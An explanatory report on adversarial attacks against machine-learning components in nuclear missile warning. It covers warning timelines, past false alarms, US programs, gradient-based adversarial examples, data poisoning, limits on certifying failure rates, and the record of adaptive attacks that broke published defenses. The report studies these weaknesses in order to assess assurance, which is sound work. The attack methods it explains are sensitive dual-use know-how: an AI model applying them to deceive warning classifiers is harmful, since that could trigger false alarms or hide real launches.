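# Whether machine learning in nuclear warning can be assured against adversarial attack

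## How missile warning works and where machine learning would enter it

Missile warning means detecting ballistic-missile launches, judging whether they threaten anyone, and telling national leaders in time for them to act. The United States, Russia and China each run a warning system that relies on infrared satellites and large radars. The sensors produce far more data than operators can study, and most of it is noise, so military planners are interested in machine learning, which derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, as older software does.

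A *warning model* is a machine-learning component that detects, classifies or ranks possible missile launches for a nuclear warning system. It is well documented that someone who understands how a machine-learning model responds to its inputs can often craft an input that makes it err. A state planning a nuclear attack, or hoping to provoke one, would have strong reason to try. Whether anyone could know in advance that a warning model will withstand deliberate deception depends partly on where it sits in the system and how many minutes people have to catch its mistakes.

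### From launch to the president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timeline of the US chain, but it is one former launch officer's reconstruction, not an official schedule. The timeline starts when a Russian missile leaves its launcher. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, and a US infrared satellite detects the hot plume about one minute into the burn.

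The satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. The Space Force retired the last two satellites of its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A ground station at Buckley, Colorado, turns the raw data into event reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly declassified 2011 instruction that governed this processing, though later orders may have replaced it. The instruction splits the job into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means sorting launches that threaten US interests from those that don't, by features such as location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the result to command centers.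 According to the instruction, each step has a rate of anomalous reports that operators can adjust but never bring to zero.

In Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America) and Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) have until minute four to declare no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threat exists. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president and whichever advisers can be reached. At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command spends a minute briefing the president on the threat and the response options. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight sometime between minutes ten and fifteen. The president deliberates until about minute seventeen, and the launch order goes out by minute twenty. US missiles start to leave their silos at about minute twenty-two,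 and the first Russian warheads land a few minutes later.

The radars matter because, under a long-standing US practice called *dual phenomenology*, two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics must both confirm a launch. The pair is usually infrared and radar, although War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives infrared and nuclear-detonation sensors as an example. A fault in one kind of sensor should show up as a disagreement with the other. But in Blair's sequence, the confidence report, the call to the president and the briefing all come before the radars can provide any data. For roughly the first ten minutes, the warning depends on the satellites and the software that processes their data.

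Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair allows about seven minutes for deliberation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimate of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two to three minutes at best, once officials have taken the time to rule out a false alarm. All of these figures assume a president who wants to keep the option of *launch under attack*, which means firing US land-based missiles after enemy missiles have left the ground but before they destroy their targets. Keeping that option is a policy choice, and a government willing to wait for detonations could take the time to find out whether a doubtful warning was real. Early radars made launch under attack conceivable by giving about fifteen minutes' notice,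 and satellites made it more robust in the early 1970s, as the National Security Archive recounts. Planners wrote the option into US war plans and official weapons policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019).

The US satellites and ground station that provide strategic warning also provide *theater* warning, which alerts troops abroad to shorter-range missiles. Those missiles arrive quickly, so theater commanders accept more false reports to get warnings sooner, while strategic warning is supposed to be unambiguous. Hayes notes that a data-quality or cyber problem in the shared equipment could affect both. He also notes that, as a safeguard, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a theater missile message, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

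### Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about the other two chains. In *Route to Armageddon*, Postol (2022) argued that Russia's newest warning satellites still look toward the edge of the Earth, and that Russia has given up on using them to watch for launches worldwide. If so, a missile fired from a submarine would first appear on radar, with seven or eight minutes left. He estimated that Russian leaders have a quarter to a third of the warning time American leaders have. These conclusions are one analyst's inferences from orbits and geometry.

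The best public figures for China come from the Pentagon's annual report of December 2025. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the report, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes. Large ground radars then supplement the satellites, and together they may allow China to fire back before the first detonation.

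China therefore has the hardware for dual phenomenology. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't have the rule, though they concede that nobody can say so with high confidence from published journals. Their main evidence is a line of Chinese military research that uses machine learning to merge readings from several sensors into one result. Merging can reduce the effect of noise in any single sensor, but it can also make it hard for an operator to tell whether two physically different sensors agreed or one of them dominated the result, which is the information dual phenomenology is meant to provide.

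### Three false alarms

Missile warning data is often ambiguous. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?* reports that US officers held 3,703 routine conferences over missile displays between January 1979 and June 1980. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack, and five went on to a threat assessment conference, which is more serious.

The alarm of November 9, 1979 was one of those five. Someone had accidentally fed data simulating a massive Soviet attack into NORAD's computers, and the displays showed the attack as real. Ten interceptors took off and crews at about a thousand missile silos went on alert. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar sites directly, found that no sensor had detected a launch, and stood the forces down.

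In June 1980 a failed computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment sent false missile counts to command posts, and bomber crews started their engines. The counts changed without any sensible pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no attack.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 began earlier in the warning chain, at the sensors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached the infrared satellites, and the processing system classified it as five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because ground radar had not confirmed any of the missiles and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five.

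The 1983 alarm is the closest of these cases to an error that a warning model might make, or might avoid, because the system misclassified genuine sensor data. In each case, someone checked the alarm against something the fault had not affected: the raw sensor feeds in 1979 and 1980, and the radars and basic strategic reasoning in 1983. It was luck that these accidental faults left the checks intact, but an enemy who knows which checks the officers will make can plan for them.

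### Current programs

Machine learning is appealing mostly because it could give decision-makers more time. In a study of presidential decision-making, the Institute for Defense Analyses suggested relieving the time pressure either with new sensors or by getting more out of the data from existing ones. Several US projects aim to get more out of existing data.

The most concrete example is Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the Space Force's own figures. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or five or six real events a month. The software labels each track real or false using dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on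 more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real event. That would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. If the study's tracks had the same mix as the operational ones, only about 80 of them were real, which is too few to give much confidence about real events that nobody has yet recorded.

Accounts of what happens to a rejected track don't quite match. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would present even a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters for deception because only a filter that removes tracks, rather than labeling them, can completely hide a missile from the people meant to catch the filter's errors.

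Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would go into the SBIRS ground stations and enter operational use in 2025. It is not publicly clear whether it did. Neither Sodders nor C4ISRNET mentions a nuclear role, but there is still strong reason to infer one, because the SBIRS ground stations feed both strategic and theater warning.

The evidence for the Space Force's framework of March 2026 is weaker. The framework sorts AI tools into three tiers, and the most specialized, "mission-specific" AI, serves a single operational unit. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* says this tier "could include" an application that helps missile-warning operators determine instantly what type of missile they are tracking. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) drops the "could" and presents the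 tool as already existing. The framework has no documented nuclear role. If the Space Force built such a tool for a strategic warning unit, its errors would matter because, under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzed, the reported type of a missile prompts particular actions at higher levels.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes software that would merge satellite imagery, radar, video and intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst for a decision, run under human supervision, or feed "automated workflows". Peck presents the project as missile defense. In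 *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) interprets this project and Northrop Grumman's as potential steps toward AI in nuclear early warning, but the military has not announced such a use. If the software were used in nuclear warning, the worry that Richter and Tom raise about merged verdicts in China would apply to it too.

Around January 2020, a Raytheon engineer told Fox News that the company was building AI into FORGE, a new ground system for infrared warning satellites. The article presented the work as a way to alert commanders faster to a nuclear attack. Some of the AI would match incoming data against known patterns, and some would perform deeper analysis, "essentially making decisions" in the article's words. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance* shows that FORGE software has since entered service with more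 automation. But automation does not require a learned model, so Raytheon's claim remains a vendor's description of its plans.

### How an attacker fools a classifier

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to a category. In missile warning, the input might be an object's track, written as a list of numbers for speed, altitude, brightness and so on, and the output a score between 0 and 1 for "missile". A score above a threshold chosen by operators raises an alert. Engineers train the program on examples rather than writing the scoring rule by hand. They collect many tracks with known answers, define a *loss* that measures how far the program's scores are from those answers, and adjust the program's internal settings, called parameters, to reduce the loss. To choose the adjustments, they use the *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall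 if that parameter increased slightly.

An attacker runs the same calculation the other way round. He leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which tells him how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the track. Then he shifts every number a little in the direction that makes the loss worse. For an input x with correct answer y, parameters θ and loss L, the simplest version is

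x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ε caps the change to any one number and "sign" keeps only the direction of each component, up or down. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. If the classifier gets x′ wrong, x′ is an *adversarial example*: an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

Small changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's score because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and converts the sum into a score. Random noise of size 0.02 on every pixel mostly cancels out, typically moving the sum by about 0.02. An attacker who changes each pixel by the same amount, but chooses the direction according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as much. With the usual (logistic)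 conversion, that can take a score from 0.73 down to 0.27. For more than a decade, researchers have used gradient attacks to fool real neural networks, which are more complex than this sum.

How well this works depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and its parameters, so he can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with partial access might be able to submit inputs and read the scores. He can then estimate the gradient by varying the input and watching how the score changes. Or he might know what kind of model it is and what data it was trained on. He can then train a substitute, attack that, and expect the same inputs to work on the real model, since inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. An attacker with no access can still build a substitute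 from guesswork and his own data, but the attack is less likely to work.

Secrecy gives a nuclear warning model some protection, because a foreign government can't submit tracks to it and see the scores. But that government might steal the model, and it already knows something about the training data. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the Northrop Grumman software trains on real-world data and that engineers add new foreign weapons as they appear. A state whose test launches are part of that data has its own records of them and can partly control what future launches look like. An attacker who can corrupt training data, a tactic known as *poisoning*, may not need to alter anything on the day of the attack.

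What attackers can change matters as much as what they know. An attacker inside the ground network could alter any number in a track. One without that access can change only what the sensors observe, by modifying the rocket or its flight path, using decoys, or creating sources of heat or light on the ground.

### Two goals for an attacker, and three questions about a model

An attacker may want to cause a false alarm or a missed attack. For theater warning, Strategic Command's instruction, as Hayes quotes it, defines a "false report" as one that operators release for an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" as a real missile event that they fail to release. Moving a classifier's threshold makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. Views on which error matters more also differ between countries. Richter and Tom cite a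 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, whose authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections.

Even a short delay in detection can help an attacker. Suppose a deception keeps the satellite-based confidence below "medium" until the radars detect the missiles at minute ten to fifteen. On Blair's timeline, the president must give an order by about minute seventeen and a half. That would leave two and a half to seven and a half minutes for notification, briefing and decision, where the normal sequence allows more than thirteen. The motive for a false alarm is less obvious, since few states would want to bring a nuclear strike on themselves. But a third party might want to set two rivals against each other, and a run of false alarms could teach operators to distrust their sensors before a real attack. Under dual phenomenology, a convincing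 false alarm requires two kinds of sensor to agree, which a single deception may or may not achieve, but suppressing one of them may be enough to cause delay.

Discussions of a model's "reliability" tend to combine three separate questions: whether it works on ordinary data, whether it resists known attacks, and whether anyone can show that it resists attacks nobody has tried yet. Engineers can measure performance on ordinary data with tracks they held back from training, and the 80 percent figure for the Northrop Grumman software is a measure of this kind. To find out whether the model resists known attacks, testers have to run those attacks against it; Sodders and C4ISRNET describe no such test. The simple classifier above could do very well on ordinary data and withstand random noise, yet still fail against an attacker who followed its gradient. A list of failed attacks can't show that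 the model resists untried ones, because the enemy can design a new attack after testing has finished. Showing that would take an argument that covers everything the enemy could do within a stated threat model, and some reason to believe that the real enemy will stay within it.

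## Why a deliberate attack has no failure rate to certify

Engineers who build dangerous machines often set a maximum acceptable failure rate. Civil aviation and nuclear weapon design have two of the strictest, but neither rate covers deliberate deception, so both are of limited use as targets for a warning model.

### Two one-in-a-billion targets

US rules require any *catastrophic* failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable". Such a failure would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of a type. This corresponds to an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion or less per flight hour. Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of times they expect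 the failure over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit of one failure in a billion hours from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this limit, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

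The FAA treats the number as a guideline and leaves out things that nobody can quantify. It considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of errors by crews or mechanics. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rule because too many different factors can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The calculation doesn't cover attackers either. Engineers must allow for external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts".

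The nuclear limits followed two accidents that scattered radioactive material but caused no nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a US bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule, Greenland. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter setting out what engineers now call the *Walske criteria*. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces the wording. The limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation "due to bomb (warhead) component malfunctions", before the weapon receives the signal that must precede arming. The probability must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal storage and operation, or one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire.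 Both limits assume "the absence of any input signals except for specified signals", such as those for monitoring.

The one-in-a-million limit is the closer model for a warning system because it assumes that something has already gone wrong, so nobody has to estimate how often bombers crash. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter with a later version of the limits, even includes a bullet or missile strike among the abnormal conditions. But the engineering behind the limit mostly protects against physical effects. Each weapon has switches that close the firing circuit only when they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses. Designers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity have far less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing. A person who knows the pattern could send it on the first try. To stop people, the Department of Defense relies on guards,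 background checks, a two-person rule and mock attacks, and its security standard lists objectives without attaching a probability to them.

### What testing can show without an enemy

A warning model would need at least two measures of failure. One is the hourly rate of false alarms, which can happen at any time. The other is the probability that the model misses an attack when one occurs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this second kind of measure, the probability of failure each time the system has to act, for equipment like a reactor's emergency shutdown system. It would be very hard to show by testing that either figure was as low as one in a billion.

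Suppose testers run a model on n independent cases and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np reaches about 3. So the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that p is no higher than one in a billion, they need about three billion trials without a failure.

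At about 6,500 potential missile events a month, the Space Force would need about 38,000 years to collect three billion. Real launches are much rarer. If Northrop Grumman's proof-of-concept study contained about 80 real events and the software kept them all, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at nearly 4 percent, or one real launch in 27. Simulation can supply many more cases, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of events the simulator produces.

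Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, did a similar calculation for a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. To see one failure, testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1,141,550 years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. From the record of one program's debugging, they estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a comparable target, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation.

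Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with what an observer believed beforehand. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has even odds of running for another t₀ hours, so a median of a billion hours to failure requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Strong prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before he starts.

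According to Wolfgang, a failure probability of one in a million is almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons. So weapon designers put two independent safety subsystems in series, each with a failure probability of no more than one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a combined probability of no more than one in a million, but this is valid only if the subsystems really are independent.

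For software, the assumption that failures are independent is hard to defend. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each answer, where each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Experiments have found that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are difficult for every version. An attacker who faces several models would look for those inputs.

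All of these calculations also assume that the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that testers had no way to convert it into a figure for a different one. Peacetime tracks are a poor guide to the first hour of a nuclear war, when an enemy is deciding what the sensors detect.

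### Random failures and chosen ones

Suppose one input in a billion fools a warning model. Testers who draw a billion inputs at random have a 37 percent chance of finding none that do, since (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 is about 0.37. An attacker doesn't have to draw at random. If he has a copy of the model, he may be able to use its gradient to find such an input in a few steps. He can then use that input repeatedly until someone notices and changes the model.

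The simple image classifier described earlier adds up 10,000 weighted pixel values. Suppose it scores an image at 0.73 and the alert threshold is 0.5. If every pixel changes by 0.02 in a random direction, the chance that the score falls below the threshold is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰ (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers). This failure rate under random noise is lower than any aviation rule requires. But an attacker who chooses the direction of each change can push the score below the threshold every time with changes of the same size.

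The overall failure rate has to include both. Let r be the chance that the model fails on an ordinary input, a the chance that an input comes from an attacker, and q the chance that his attack works. Then

P(failure) = (1 − a) · r + a · q

Suppose r, the failure rate on ordinary data, is one in a billion, one input in a million comes from an attacker, and one attack in ten works. Attacks then add one in ten million to the total failure rate, a hundred times as much as ordinary failures. Reducing r further would barely change the total.

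For missed attacks, r hardly matters. The failure rate is measured per real nuclear attack, and a state that launches one has every reason to deceive the sensors if it can. So a is close to 1, and the failure rate is close to q.

Neither a nor q is a fixed property of the model. If a spy steals the parameters, q can rise suddenly even though the software hasn't changed. An attacker can also try many deceptions on a substitute model and use only the one that works best, so his success rate could be much higher than the average across all the attacks that testers tried.

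The value of a depends on whether the attacker expects to succeed and what he stands to gain, and the defense affects both. A stronger model might deter him or lead him to target the radars instead. A certificate could make an attack more attractive if it persuades officers to trust the model more and check it less. A long quiet period wouldn't establish the value of a, because an enemy with a deception that works has good reason to save it for the day he needs it. The rule of three assumes independent trials with a constant chance of failure, but here the enemy chooses when a trial happens and what it consists of.

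### Putting probabilities on an enemy

*Probabilistic risk analysis* is a standard way to estimate the danger from complex systems such as nuclear reactors. Analysts list the chains of events that could lead to disaster, give each step a probability, multiply along each chain and add up the results. US homeland security agencies used similar methods for terrorism. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", partly because it ignores correlations between the three terms. He also argued that analysts can get the risk wrong if they assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions instead of modeling how the opponent pursues his goals as he learns. The same year, the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, objected to its fixed probabilities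 for terrorists' decisions and called for models of an intelligent adversary.

When the probability of an attack, a, is correlated with its probability of success, q, multiplying their averages can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy has stolen the warning model. If he has it, he will attack in a crisis and succeed 90 percent of the time. If he doesn't, an attack would succeed only 1 percent of the time, so he won't try. An analyst who estimates the two terms separately gets an average a of 10 percent and an average q of about 10 percent, and multiplies them to get a risk of about 1 percent. The true risk is 10 percent times 90 percent, or 9 percent, so the analyst understates it by a factor of about nine even though both averages are correct.

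Intelligence analysts routinely give probabilities for what an enemy will do. But these are judgments about someone's choices, and testers can't measure them the way they would measure how often a valve sticks.

*Adversarial risk analysis* is meant to make that judgment explicit. Defenders write down what the attacker might want, know and be able to do, and assign probabilities where they are unsure. Then they work out his best choice in each case to estimate how likely he is to attack. Suppose he attacks whenever he thinks his chance of success is above some threshold, and the true chance, which he knows, is 10 percent. If the defenders consider every threshold from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, they expect him to attack 10 percent of the time, and the risk of a successful attack is 1 percent. If they think he is so desperate that his threshold must be below 10 percent, they expect him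 to attack every time, and the risk is 10 percent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from what the defenders assume about the attacker's state of mind, and no test of the model can check that assumption.

Using game theory, defenders can avoid assumptions about motive by setting a to 1 and letting q be the success rate of the best attack available. But they must assume that they know everything the attacker can do and can find his best option. If they overlook an attack, the result may be far too optimistic. If they put no limits on the attacker, he always succeeds in the analysis, because he can replace the entire input with data showing an empty sky.

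Recent statistical work puts limits on the attacker and estimates q from a random sample. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) fix one attack algorithm and a maximum size of change. They run the attack on inputs the model didn't see in training and count the cases where the model was right before the attack and wrong after it. They look for the attack settings that do the most damage, since a defender can't control which the attacker will use. Then they apply a hypothesis test, which limits the chance of declaring a model safe when its true failure rate under attack is above a chosen level. Their experiments used 1,000 images, a maximum acceptable failure rate of 10 percent and a 5 percent limit on the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe.

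A 10 percent failure rate is far above one in a billion. Even if every attack in the sample fails, the test reduces to the same (1 − p)ⁿ that gives the rule of three, so 1,000 images can certify a failure rate of about 0.3 percent at best. Certifying one in a billion would again take three billion examples, and someone would have to attack each one. The guarantee also covers only the chosen attack algorithm. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the risk from an adversary who was free to make changes of any size.

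*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the failure rate from the training data alone, without naming an attack algorithm. It works mainly with support vector regression, a method that predicts a band in which a value should fall. The user defines a region of possible alterations around each data point, and the point counts as a failure if any alteration in the region takes it outside the band. This guarantee is stronger than one tied to a named attack, because it covers every alteration in the region, including ones nobody has thought to try. But someone still has to choose the region, and a real attacker may go outside it.

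Both methods assume that the original data points are independent random draws from a single source, and that the attacker only alters those points. That fits someone who tampers with a stream of ordinary photographs. But a state planning a nuclear strike also shapes the original data by choosing the missiles, launch sites, flight paths and the weather it launches in, and a sample of past launches can't be a random draw from a plan the enemy has kept secret.

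## The record of broken defenses

If an enemy launching a nuclear attack will almost certainly try to deceive the sensors, a warning model's value depends on how well it resists deception. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to build classifiers that resist adversarial examples, mostly using photographs. They typically propose a defense and report that known attacks fail against it. Often someone then writes an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defense, and most of the protection disappears. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

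### Defensive distillation

An early case was *defensive distillation*, in which engineers train one network and then train a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the method cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. They explained that distillation shrank the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the one-step gradient attack described earlier.

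Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a refutation the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They traced the tiny gradients to the network's last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities. When there are two categories and their raw scores differ by d, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵈ), or about e⁻ᵈ when d is large. A gap of 7 gives a factor of about 0.001. If training makes all the raw scores ten times larger, the gap becomes 70 and the factor falls to about 4 × 10⁻³¹, which a computer will often round to zero. But this scaling doesn't change which category has the highest score, so the network is as easy to fool as before.

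Carlini and Wagner scaled a distilled network's raw scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to give the wrong answer they had chosen on 96.4 percent of images of handwritten digits. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

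### How a defense hides the gradient

Distillation left the network's weakness in place but hid the gradient that attackers use to find it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) looked for the same flaw in papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine defenses in those papers claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven hid the gradient, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

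One of the seven was *thermometer encoding*. An ordinary classifier receives the brightness of each pixel as a number between 0 and 1. Thermometer encoding replaces that number with a row of ones and zeros showing which of several thresholds it exceeds. With ten thresholds, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six (0.1 through 0.6).

The steps between levels leave an attacker with no gradient to follow. Raising the brightness from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the classifier's score doesn't move and the gradient for that pixel is zero. When the brightness passes 0.7, the next digit flips, and the gradient doesn't exist at that point.

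The designers knew this and tested their model with an attack that searched over the ones and zeros. The model correctly classified 50 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. Adding *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked images, raised the figure to 80 percent.

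Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the model's answer. But when they worked backward to find the gradient, they treated each digit as a ramp instead of a step:

gₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

Here x is the pixel's brightness and k is the number of the threshold. The ramp is flat below its threshold and rises with a slope of one above it. The rest of the network is smooth, so an attacker can calculate how the loss responds to each digit. For a pixel at 0.66, the first six ramps are rising, so the attacker uses the sum of the responses for the first six digits as the pixel's gradient. This gradient is approximate but good enough to follow over many small steps.

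Under a stronger attack, the accuracy of the model with the encoding fell from 50 percent to zero, or from 80 percent to 30 percent when the model was also adversarially trained. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50 percent, so adding the encoding made the model worse. The adversarially trained model had learned to resist only a weak attack.

Other defenses hid the gradient with randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced its accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

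The thermometer results had contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the designers' own attack, which had full access to the defended model, had left it at 80 percent. An attacker with more information should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list misses some cases and can't establish that a defense is sound.

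### Thirteen more defenses

Almost nobody tested defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, but nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defenses. They got past all thirteen using only techniques other researchers had already published. A common mistake in testing was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.

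One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately made the gradient unreliable. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image. Another defense relied so heavily on randomness that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the image until the network got it wrong.

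| Defense | How it hid the gradient | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Steps | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Steps | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a second network cleans the image) | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
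| k-Winners-Take-All | Jumps | 13.1% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Jumps | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Combining weak defenses doesn't make a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) reports that several combinations were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

### Adversarial training

The two defenses from ICLR 2018 that didn't hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

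min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than ε. Such a change is a *norm-bounded perturbation*, meaning that its size, by a fixed mathematical measure, stays under a set limit. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding parameters that do well even against the attacker's best change. In practice, engineers attack each training image with several gradient steps and then train the model to classify the result correctly. They can't be sure these steps find the true maximum, so the method proves nothing about attacks they haven't run.

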